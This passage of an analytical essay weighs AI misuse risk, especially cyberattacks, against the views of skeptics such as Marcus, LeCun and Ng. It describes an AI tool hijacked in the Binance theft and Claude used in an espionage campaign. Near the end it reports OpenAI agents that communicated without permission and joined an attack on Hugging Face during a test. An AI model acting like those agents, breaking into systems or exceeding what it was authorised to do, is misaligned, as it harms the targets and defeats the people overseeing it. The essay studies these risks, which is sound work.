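Nobody has yet shown a large rise in attacks overall. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in late September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in observed attacks. This is probably the skeptics' best evidence, but it covers only a few months, and victims of espionage often find out late or never.

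### Wide access or slow repair

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe says he thinks AI can favour defenders if they are allowed to use it. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software before they release it. They also have more room to improve, because they are already losing, while well-resourced attackers can get into any organisation without AI. Saxe wants companies to sell their best hacking models widely, with monitoring, since he expects serious attackers to avoid a monitored service. He argues that if attackers use open models anyway, restrictions mainly hurt defenders.

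Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, doubts that defenders can move fast enough. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) observes that an attacker who fails just tries again, while a defender's mistake may shut down a payroll or a hospital, so every change to the defences has to pass through reviews, budgets and meetings. Ellis's favourite example is an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something that predates the iPhone.

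Ellis also thinks defenders are using AI in the wrong places. Most defensive products deal with new code or sort alerts, but Chinese state hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon hide in forgotten routers and obsolete operating systems. Finding another thousand flaws in a modern browser does not help some victims of a related group, Salt Typhoon, who say their networks are fully infested and who have no concrete plan to get the intruders out.

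Saxe and Ellis disagree mainly about what slows defenders down. Saxe thinks it is partly a lack of access and good products, which AI companies could fix, while Ellis attributes it to the nature of the job. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a reason to side with Ellis, at least for now. In Martin's summary, Chismon argues that an attack has a clear sign of success, which suits an automated tool, while a defence often has none. A defensive agent also works on live systems, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. The NCSC is building AI defences, but Chismon says organisations can't wait for them.

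Saxe's own writing weakens one of his arguments. He notes that attackers had AI for several years without transforming their methods, and that "the sky has not fallen". But in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he attributes part of this to attackers' fear of being watched. Until June 2026, anyone who wanted a first-rate agent had to use a company's servers, which recorded every request. GLM-5.2 removed that obstacle, because a criminal can run it in private and train it never to refuse. If monitoring held attackers back, the quiet years before June are weak evidence about the years after. Saxe expected attackers to automate in earnest before the end of 2026.

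Saxe would answer that this makes it more urgent to equip defenders with AI, and on that narrower point he seems right, because keeping a closed model from hospitals and their suppliers does not protect them from an open one. But he is too optimistic in supposing that defenders who get access will fix their systems. Many of the weaknesses he wants to fix, such as missing login checks and old software with known flaws, have had well-known remedies for years. Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also say that familiar controls can largely contain the threat. They may be right about what would work, but many organisations have never put those controls in place.

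A company that writes its own software, updates it automatically and employs a security team has most of the advantages that Saxe describes, while a water utility with 20-year-old equipment has almost none. AI could therefore make the best-defended systems safer while putting the worst-defended ones, which include many vital services, at greater risk.

### Thirty years of predicted disasters

People have been predicting a cyber catastrophe since the 1990s. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and that they expected it within six to twelve months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) likens these rehearsals to the "day after" cyber exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in the 1990s. One RAND scenario involved devastating Iranian cyberattacks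 on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson judges that in the actual war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks were the least effective of Iran's responses.

Lawson objects that stories of cyber disaster treat it as certain, that journalists take the worry of important people as evidence, and that companies tell these stories to Congress to get policies that suit them. He does not object to planning. AI companies do have an interest in telling such stories, because describing a model as dangerous also makes it sound capable.

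The failure of earlier predictions of cyber catastrophe is good evidence against a constant risk as high as 10% a year, because at that rate the probability of 30 years without a catastrophe would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But the record is too short to distinguish a risk of 2% a year from zero, since at 2% there would be a better than even chance of 30 years without a catastrophe. The record also comes from a period when few people could mount a serious attack.

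AI may change this last condition. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that there had been a lot of hype about catastrophe in the past, but he still named the spread of potent tools to new actors as the most worrying development. Lawson's history is a good reason to ignore a forecast that rests only on a company's alarm, but a weaker reason to ignore measurements of what models can do.

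### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

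The Binance hack is awkward evidence for almost any view of AI risk, because the loss was enormous but people planned the theft and did much of the important work. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that no other step required AI. If the thieves could have reached the money another way, AI added little risk, however large the loss.

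The case is also awkward for skeptics because Schneier had ranked attacks on AI systems below the other kinds of AI hacking, yet this one contributed to a multibillion-dollar theft. Low-stakes testing might not have helped either, since a tool can behave perfectly for honest staff and still be useful to a thief who takes it over.

The theft provides very little evidence about open-weight models or refusals. A ban on GLM-5.2 would not have protected Binance from its own software. The relevant principle is least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor invoke against giving models personal data. Organisations that rush to adopt AI for defence will have to follow it too, or they will give attackers something new to hijack.

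### From costly crime to catastrophe

Six billion dollars is a huge sum for thieves, but only about 6% of the $100 billion that OpenAI reportedly uses as its threshold for severe harm, and the theft did not shut down a hospital or power station. Money is also a poor measure of how close an attack comes to catastrophe. CovertSwarm's *Everyone has a plan until you get punched in the face* gives figures for two British cases. An attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer cost over £300 million. An attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, cost £32.7 million, but the NCSC linked it to at least one patient's death.

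An attack on a service like Synnovis would have to hit many such services at once to become catastrophic. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their computers on a given day, and the failures are independent, about ten will be down on a typical day. The others can take their patients, and there is practically no chance that 100 will fail together. If all 1,000 depend on one flawed program, the average is still ten, but it comes from a 1% chance that they all fail on the same day, when no hospital is left to take the patients.

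Software can already spread widely without AI. WannaCry, a ransomware program from 2017, moved from network to network by itself. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that it reached between 3 million and 16 million computers, but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because someone had activated its kill switch. Defenders can't rely on that kind of luck. AI could make such an attack more likely by finding a flaw that many networks share, or by adapting the attack to thousands of networks that don't share one.

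To be catastrophic, a cyberattack would also have to cause lasting damage. A hospital with good backups may be working again in days, and a bank can often correct its records. A catastrophe on the scale of a winter without electricity would require attackers to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or to keep disabling the network faster than engineers could repair it. Both are much harder than stealing passwords, and the second requires a long operation against defenders who would by then be alert. AI agents' unreliability still gives some protection against such an operation, but less as they get better at long tasks.

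Finally, a catastrophic cyberattack requires an attacker who wants to cause one. A ransomware gang needs victims who can recover and pay, and it has good reason to fear what a government would do after thousands of deaths. North Korean thieves want the money they steal to keep its value. A state at war may want the long blackout that a criminal would avoid, and it already has skilled hackers and the patience to break into an enemy's networks years in advance. AI helps such a state more by adding labour than by adding knowledge. The loner who could not have broken into 14 companies without Claude is a new kind of criminal, but the attacker best able to cause a catastrophe is probably still a government that could cause much of that damage today and has so far chosen not to.

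## Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and other deep-learning skeptics on malicious use

Critics of deep learning mostly agree that language models are weaker than they look, but they disagree about how much harm a criminal could do with one. Yann LeCun thinks the models give attackers little help and that defenders with better AI will stay ahead. Gary Marcus thinks even weak systems can do great damage when anyone can use them and nobody fully controls them. This disagreement matters more as models improve, because LeCun's reassurance depends on what the models can't do, while Marcus's warning about criminals would apply even more strongly to better models.

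### Mediocre AI in bad hands

Marcus set out his view of misuse in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he distinguishes the risk from superintelligent machines that escape human control from "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and has a lot of access to the world. In the near term, he was worried about companies such as Adept, not about superintelligence. Adept, a startup, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, even though the models often made things up.

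Marcus's argument rests mainly on access to power. He points out that people of fairly ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, and that what mattered was how much power they had. In principle, "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". Marcus and LeCun can therefore agree that language models aren't very intelligent and still disagree about the danger, because Marcus thinks intelligence is the wrong thing to measure.

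Gary Marcus uses "MAI risk" to mean the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, and it includes both accidents and misuse. Errors cause the accidents, but they only inconvenience a fraudster, who can try again. More reliable AI should therefore reduce accidents but make misuse worse.

An unreliable system can still be useful for deception. Chatbots invent facts, which is a serious defect in a legal brief but not in propaganda, as long as the inventions are plausible. Marcus quotes a report that Europol published the day before his essay. Europol expected language models to make phishing faster, more convincing and much more common, and expected criminals to use them to imitate how a particular person or group writes. These uses require fluency, which the systems of 2023 already had, but not an understanding of the world.

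Marcus then goes much further, suggesting that terrorists who use AI, perhaps alongside mass propaganda, might set off a nuclear war or release something deadlier than Covid-19. In June 2023 he gave the news agency AFP a more concrete scenario, reported in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. Someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates to nuclear war. This scenario requires very little skill from AI, because the weapons already exist and politicians make the fatal mistake, so a skeptic can't dismiss it by pointing to the limits of language models. But it is also hard to see what risk AI adds, since an ordinary hacker or a false rumour could start the same quarrel.

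In the 2023 essay, Marcus declined to estimate how likely any of this was. He wrote that nobody had an "earthly idea", that a figure of 1% he had tweeted was only a thought experiment, and that the true number was not zero. When Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, wanted to see AI ranked against other threats, Marcus answered that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer and that doctors should still work on sepsis. That is a good reply when the precaution is a small burden, like a seatbelt law, but it is less helpful for a measure such as a ban on open-weight models, because a government considering one needs at least a rough idea of how much risk the ban would remove.

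### Likely catastrophe, unlikely extinction

In May 2025 Marcus appeared on the podcast *Doom Debates*, whose host, Liron Shapira, argued that AI would probably wipe out humanity. Marcus thought a catastrophe was likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely". By mid-July, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he had raised his estimate of the chance of extinction to "maybe 3%". He described this as much higher than a month earlier but didn't give the earlier number.

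The figure is still low because Marcus thinks humans are too genetically diverse, widespread and resourceful to wipe out easily. A low estimate for extinction is therefore very weak evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. A pathogen that killed 50 million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but more than 99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people would survive it. Even something that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive.

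Marcus writes that his main fears have been "about bad actors, rather than malicious robots per se". He adds that someone could eventually stop most of their attacks, including those by people who brew biological weapons at home, though perhaps only after a lot of damage. This offers little reassurance about bioterrorism, because stopping an attack eventually is enough to prevent extinction but may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. An epidemic that doctors contain in its second year can already have killed millions.

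Marcus changed his figure because of Elon Musk. He listed what it might take to "really screw up the planet", including a person with worldwide reach, influence over governments and the news, and a taste for risk, and a powerful AI system that the person only partly controls. He thought Musk fitted the description. When Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025, Musk said he had more or less accepted that AI might turn out badly and would at least like to be alive to see it. Grok had also been producing antisemitic messages, and the company's explanation suggested to Marcus that xAI was managing the model by trial and error. Musk also planned to build billions of robots, and the US Defense Department had begun to use Grok.

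This is the access argument again, with an AI that is "not necessarily very smart" and an owner who gives it access. But it isn't clearly about misuse, because Marcus's final worry is that some exceptionally powerful and reckless person could accidentally release an AI that does great harm. If the owner doesn't want the harm, the event is closer to an accident, so it would be a mistake to cite the 3% as an estimate of what terrorists or criminals will do. The usual policies against misuse would not help much, since refusal training and export controls don't restrain the person who owns the company.

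In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television host Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. On 10 September, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Cooper didn't need to worry about that. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marcus says that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but calls Coxon's picture of how people at the two companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)".

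Marcus rejects the inference that a dangerous machine would cause human extinction. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or that they are superintelligent yet. Even if both were true, he writes, someone would still have to explain how the machine would kill everybody, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation from people who expect this. It is reasonable to ask for the same explanation when the threat is a terrorist with an excellent AI, who would also have to reach every island and mountain village. But an attacker who wants to black out one country doesn't have to solve that problem, so Marcus's objection doesn't rule out smaller catastrophes.

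Less than a month later, Marcus was warning that AI would kill people. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026), published on 5 October, reports that he considers self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient and thinks they leave infrastructure vulnerable. This did not reverse his earlier position, because AI could cause deaths without coming close to causing extinction.

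Marcus's attention seems to have shifted in 2026. On 26 September, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) discussed an Axios report about security incidents involving AI companies' agents. Most had caused no known real-world harm, but Marcus wanted to hear about the others and complained that the US government had done nothing. These incidents were largely failures by companies to contain their own products, whereas his 2023 essay was mostly about criminals and terrorists. Marcus has not withdrawn the earlier warning, but his autumn 2026 posts alone might not show that bad actors had been his main fear.

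### LeCun's comparison with a search engine

LeCun explained his view of misuse in two interviews in early 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He told TIME on 26 January that language models learn from public data, can't invent new things and more or less regurgitate what they have read, "which means you can get it from Google". He said a new study by the research organisation RAND had found that the models of the time did not make it easier to come up with a recipe for a biological weapon.

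On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Yann LeCun said that having instructions for a weapon is far from being able to build one. He said that even if he wrote down exactly how to build a rocket engine, a team of 50 experienced engineers would still blow up a dozen before getting one to work.

This was a reasonable view of biology in 2024, and the later trial with 153 novices gave some support to the point about laboratory work. LeCun was wrong, however, when he also claimed that not even countries had used biological weapons, since Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War. He said countries had held back mostly because they had no idea how to protect their own people, but that fear does not restrain a group whose members expect to die.

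The comparison with a search engine is much weaker for hacking. A search engine can find instructions for attacking a server, but the reader still has to carry out the attack, which an AI agent can do for them. LeCun himself has given a good reason to expect agents to be useful here. In a speech at UN Open Source Week 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that language models are smart in just two areas, coding and mathematics, where they can invent new things "a little bit". He explained that reasoning in these fields is closely tied to language, and that computers can automatically check whether a new program or theorem is correct.

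Breaking into software meets both conditions. The tool that exploits a flaw is itself a program, and an attacker with a copy of the target can run the tool to see whether it works. LeCun's explanation of why the models are good at coding predicts that they will be good at hacking too, and that they will progress more slowly with biological weapons, because only weeks of laboratory work can show whether a procedure succeeds. His theory of deep learning fits the evidence rather well on this point, but it doesn't support his calm about cyberattacks.

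The UN speech also contains the clearest change in LeCun's view. In January 2024 he said language models basically couldn't invent anything, and in 2026 he said they could, in the two areas closest to breaking software and ciphers. His conclusion about misuse stayed the same, and in the same speech he mentioned cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons and called the dangers "very widely overstated". He had told TIME that "future systems are a different story", but he did not say what a system would have to do to count as one.

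His reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has a similar problem. Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes his verdict: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He was responding to a post in which Aisle, an AI security company, claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis of software flaws. If Aisle is right, Mythos adds less than Anthropic suggested, but attackers can also find many of the same flaws with cheap models already available, without waiting for Mythos.

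### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun also claims that defenders will win. He told TIME that society can either keep AI under wraps and hope that bad people don't get it, or open it up as widely as possible so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". Then, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". When the interviewer asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate others gave an AI that goal, LeCun repeated his answer and compared the good AIs to police and armies.

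It is not obvious why openness would keep attackers behind defenders. If AI improves by g points a month on some scale, and attackers get each model L months after defenders do, the defenders' lead is g × L points. Openness may well increase g, but when a company publishes a model's weights, L is zero for that model, so the lead is zero however fast AI improves. Defenders with an open model can stay ahead only if they have another advantage, such as more computing power or more skilled staff. A large software company has those advantages, but a small hospital usually doesn't.

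The interviewer also objected that police have a monopoly on the use of force, which open-source AI would not give anyone. LeCun replied that people in the United States can buy a gun anywhere, and that he found guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That reply seems to concede the objection. American police are numerous and well armed, but people with guns still kill a great many others, because the police usually arrive after the shooting has started. A strong defender of this kind can cut an attack short, but that may be too late for a pathogen that spreads by itself.

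AI is also a better defense against AI misuse in some fields than in others. In software security, a defender's program that looks for flaws can compete directly with an attacker's. In biology, a model can help design a vaccine, but factories still have to make it and clinics have to give it to people.

At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, LeCun shrugged off doomsday security scenarios by saying that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Spam filters are a success, and they are the kind of downstream defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But they succeed partly because their failures do little harm. If a filter catches 99.9% of a million junk emails, 1,000 still arrive, and most of the recipients delete them. Nobody would be satisfied with a defence that let one engineered pathogen in a thousand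 through. Scams are a worse example for LeCun, because they still cost people a lot of money.

LeCun does want AI to be safe. In 2024 he told Lex Fridman that open systems could have a minimum set of guardrails, at least once developers build them on the new design he favours. According to a Korean news report dated 12 October (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), he said that developers can fine-tune today's language models not to give dangerous answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards stopped casual requests, but not people who knew how to bypass them.

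LeCun also said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. This comparison suits accidents better than misuse. Strict design rules keep jets from falling apart, but protecting them from hijackers required locked cockpit doors and passenger screening.

LeCun's view of regulation leaves a similar gap. CFA Institute (2026) reported in January that he opposes regulating research and development and wants rules to apply when someone puts AI to use. That makes sense for a bank, which will follow the rules, but blackmail is already illegal, and another rule won't make much difference to a blackmailer. The deployment rules that would help against misuse are probably those that make banks, hospitals and power companies protect themselves better. LeCun's position is compatible with such rules, though they would cost money and he tends to talk about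 the harm regulation does.

### Alarm as a campaign against open models

Third, LeCun questions the motives of the people who warn about misuse. *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (Tech Newsday, 2023) reports that by October 2023 he was accusing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, in this case by getting open competitors banned.

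LeCun made the same charge two years later, when Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude for a largely automated spying campaign. The Decoder reports that Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. LeCun answered him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

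Others also doubted Anthropic's report. The Stack found growing criticism, including a complaint that Anthropic had spent the whole piece on how AI can help intruders. LeCun also reposted an analysis by someone who had asked Claude to look for evidence in the report. That test can only show what Anthropic left out, not whether the attack happened.

When a company has an interest in a conclusion, it makes sense to look for evidence from someone else. There was little independent evidence in November 2025, so some distrust was fair. By late 2026, the British and American government testing institutes had measured the hacking skill of several companies' models, and outside investigators had documented a lone hacker's break-ins with AI. Even if LeCun's suspicion of Anthropic is justified, it doesn't explain those findings.

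The espionage report was also weak evidence against open models, because the hackers had used Claude, which is closed. A senator who wanted to prevent a repeat would have started with rules for companies like Anthropic, so the report does little to show that Anthropic was trying to get open models banned.

In June 2026 LeCun criticized a US measure that kept foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes his summary: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He was being consistent, since he opposed the restriction even though it hurt a company he dislikes. But the measure also shows that restrictions on AI don't always favour closed companies, so stirring up fear of AI is a risky strategy for them.

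LeCun's accounts of the motive don't fit together well. In a post on X on 22 November 2026, he wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", which describes a calculated plan. But on 1 October he had told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and that AI company employees who follow effective altruism, a movement that has worried about AI for many years, suffer from "paranoia". Those remarks describe people who are sincere but mistaken. Both accounts may be true of different people at a company, or even of the same person, but LeCun doesn't separate these cases.

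Marcus disagrees with him here too, and thinks people at these companies really believe their warnings. He also thinks talk of extinction has made the companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time. LeCun told Forlini that such talk was the worst marketing campaign anyone could imagine.

LeCun has his own interest in open models. At Meta, he argued for releasing Llama 2, and he is now promoting Project Tapestry, an effort by institutions in many countries to train a shared open model. TechCentral.ie describes his new company, AMI Labs, as open source. This interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but by the same standard, he can't dismiss Anthropic's arguments because of its interests.

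In his November post, he was responding to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, summarizes Amodei as saying that once a company has released a model's weights, nobody can monitor how people use the model or take it back. That is true whatever Amodei hoped to gain by saying it. Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models.

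LeCun often compares AI to the printing press, and he likened Amodei's position to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. The comparison works best as an argument about the harm restrictions can do. In the UN speech he predicted that AI assistants will soon supply nearly all the information people get, and argued that it would be dangerous for democracy, minority languages and human rights if a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled them. Someone could accept this and still consider misuse a serious risk, because a ban on open models might do even more harm. But the comparison fails as an argument that the risk is small, because an AI agent can carry out a break-in, while a book can only describe one.

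### Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet and Andrew Ng

At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it. The Hub (2023) interviewed all four beforehand.

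The motion covered misuse as well as rogue machines, because research that gave a terrorist the means to kill everyone would also be an existential threat. Mitchell objected that such threats are speculation, with little evidence behind them. That objection is stronger against a superintelligence that nobody has built than against human attackers, who exist and have tried to kill large numbers of people. But because the motion was about extinction, someone could vote against it, as Marcus might well have done, and still expect criminals to do enormous damage with AI.

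François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, worried more about the people who control AI than about the machines. In a 2018 essay he argued that a company or government that chooses what people see online and measures how they react could use AI to steer the beliefs of a whole population. The system doesn't need to be very intelligent to do this, since it can learn by trial and error from millions of users.

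The attacker Chollet describes already owns the AI, as does the reckless billionaire in Marcus's essay. LeCun has a related fear, that a few companies will control what people read, but he talks mostly about bias, which can do harm without anyone intending it. These skeptics' views therefore overlap more on owners of AI abusing their power than on terrorists or hackers. LeCun's remedy is open models, which would give people alternatives to a manipulative company but would also give small groups of manipulators better tools.

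Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and popular online AI teacher, shares the skeptics' doubts about rogue AI, though unlike Marcus, he is not a critic of deep learning. He discussed misuse in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, written in late 2023, a week after he attended a US Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. He had given GPT-4 a make-believe function that would start a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and told it that humans cause most of them. In many attempts, GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign. Ng concluded that the chance of a misaligned AI accidentally wiping out humanity was "vanishingly small". He thought the main doomsday risk that deserved more study was that a person, terrorist group or state would deliberately use AI to do harm.

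Ng concedes that misuse is the right thing to worry about, but he disputes how much AI helps. His argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the gain from speeding up one part of a task is limited by that part's share of the work. In his example, if a step takes 10% of the effort and AI does it instantly, 90% of the effort remains. He thought a biological attack was like this, because it needs planning, experiments, manufacturing and a launch, and he had seen no evidence that AI would greatly speed up the whole process.

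The law is correct, but it assumes that the person could do every step anyway and that AI only saves them time. A novice who can't do one of the steps won't finish however long they work, and help with that step makes the whole task possible. The law is therefore a better guide to how much AI helps a trained biologist than to how much it helps a novice.

Amdahl's law, which Ng used to reassure people about biological weapons, gives a good reason to worry about hacking, where AI can do most of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the Chinese espionage campaign. If that share took the hackers no time, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. The true gain was probably smaller, since people had to check Claude's reports of success, some of which were false.

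Ng suspected that AI would greatly help with biological weapons only if it revealed procedures that were not public. That guess now looks too narrow, because in later tests novices gained a lot from models that explained difficult biology to them. Ng also proposed keeping non-public procedures out of training data, and stricter checks on companies that make biological organisms and on their customers. These proposals are still sensible, and they go further than one would expect from LeCun's comparison with a search engine.

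### Positions by date

| Skeptic | Concedes | Contests | On what ground | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Those who control AI could manipulate whole populations | That runaway machines are the main worry | AI can learn what sways people by choosing what they see | 2018 |
| Marcus | Criminals and terrorists could do great harm with mediocre AI | That the near-term danger is superintelligence | Access matters more than intelligence | March 2023 |
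| Mitchell | The motion did not ask about harm short of extinction | That AI research is an existential threat | Too little evidence | June 2023 |
| Ng | Deliberate misuse is the main doomsday risk worth studying | That AI makes a whole biological attack much easier | Amdahl's law | Late 2023 |
| LeCun | Future systems may be different | That language models help attackers more than a search engine does | Public training data, the difficulty of laboratory work, and better AI for defenders | January and March 2024 |
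| Marcus | Catastrophe is likely, and extinction has a chance of "maybe 3%" | That home-made biological weapons would end humanity | People are diverse and resourceful, but a reckless and powerful owner of AI adds risk | July 2025 |
| LeCun | Nothing about misuse in the reply to Murphy | That Anthropic's espionage report justifies new rules | Anthropic wants regulatory capture | November 2025 |
| Marcus | AI will cost lives, and companies can't police themselves | That AI will kill everyone by 2030 | Nobody has explained convincingly how everyone would die | September and October 2026 |
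| LeCun | Models can invent a little in coding and mathematics, and need training not to give dangerous answers | That the cyber and biological dangers justify limits on open models | The dangers are overstated, and limits would concentrate control over information | June to November 2026 |

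## Whether accepting misuse risk means accepting dangerous agents

Marcus, Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor all accept that people could use AI to do serious harm. Someone who fears autonomous AI can try to turn this concession against them:

1. Misuse becomes far more dangerous once AI can carry out long tasks alone.
2. A skeptic who accepts that danger therefore accepts that AI has, or will soon have, much of what skeptics said it lacked.
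3. The concession therefore weakens the case against dangerous agents.

This argument works against some skeptics and fails against others, because they did not all say that AI lacked the same thing.

### Where misuse depends on long tasks

The first premise is true of hacking. Suppose a break-in takes 200 steps and a criminal needs a minute to check each one. Checking every step of 100 break-ins would take about 333 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. If the criminal makes only five one-minute decisions per break-in, about as many as in the Chinese espionage campaign, 100 break-ins would take a little over eight hours of the criminal's time. An agent that works alone therefore removes one of the main limits on how many victims one person can attack.

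The premise is much less true of biological weapons, where a model can help by answering questions well while a person does the work. It is also less true of propaganda, which mostly requires fluent writing. Marcus and Ng's 2023 warnings about terrorists therefore committed them to little about agents. The argument applies more strongly to Kapoor and Narayanan, who now call cyberoffence urgent because agents can carry it out autonomously.

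### Skill, means and aims

The second premise lumps together at least three kinds of agency. An AI system executes a long task if it completes many steps and corrects its own mistakes without a person directing each step. It chooses its own means if it also decides how to do the task, perhaps in a way the person never considered or would have forbidden. It has aims of its own if it pursues something nobody asked for and that isn't just a step towards the assigned task.

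One way to test whether a system has aims of its own is to cancel its task and see whether it continues anyway, or returns to the same aim during unrelated work.

A machine can choose means without having aims. Schneier describes a robot vacuum cleaner that a researcher tried to teach not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. The researcher didn't want this result, and the vacuum cleaner had no aim of its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly separates intent from competency, two of the seven dimensions it uses to classify risks.

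It therefore takes a further argument to get from an AI's skill to its aims. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) claim separately that AI that far surpasses humans is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. A skeptic who accepts that a criminal's agents can work alone for days has accepted a modest version of the first claim but not the second, because those agents pursue the goal the criminal gave them.

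The concession should still change some people's estimates. Suppose a skeptic thought there was a 20% chance that AI would become good at long tasks, and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe in pursuit of its own aims. These invented figures give an overall chance of 0.2%. If AI is now certain to have the skill, the overall chance rises to 1%. But a skeptic who always expected AI to gain the skill, and doubted only that it would pursue such aims, has no reason to change their estimate. LeCun is closer to the first skeptic, while Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the second, since they expected capabilities to keep rising.

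### Three hard cases

A skeptic can most easily accept misuse risk without accepting dangerous agents when a criminal reviews every step an agent takes. The agent needs skill, but the criminal sets the goal and approves how the agent pursues it. Such cases may be a shrinking share of real misuse. According to the summary of Anthropic's cases that Schneier quotes, people reviewed the *important* outputs, so agents presumably did much that nobody checked.

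If a criminal gives many agents one instruction and leaves them to carry it out, this is still misuse, because the aim is the criminal's even though the agents choose the means. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president, on a near future in which malicious people intentionally deploy swarms of agents that are better equipped than any accidental swarm. Furze's *Rogue AI* (2026) mentions what may be an early example, in which a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents.

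Agents like these could also escape the control of the person who launched them. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous cyberweapons could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Such a weapon could copy itself to many parts of a network at once, which would make it harder to contain than a physical weapon. A government that released one to cause harm might then be unable to recall it.

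A person can lose control of a weapon even if it has no aims of its own. In 1988 a graduate student who wanted to measure the size of the early internet released a program now known as the Morris worm. Because of a bug, he lost control of it and it overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the network, though it was far too simple to want anything.

In the last case, an agent breaks into a system to complete a harmless task. OpenAI's agents did this in the July 2026 test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

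This was not misuse, because no user intended harm. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did. The skill involved was also narrow.

| Case | Executes a long task | Chooses its own means | Has aims of its own | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal reviews every step | In part | No | No | Yes |
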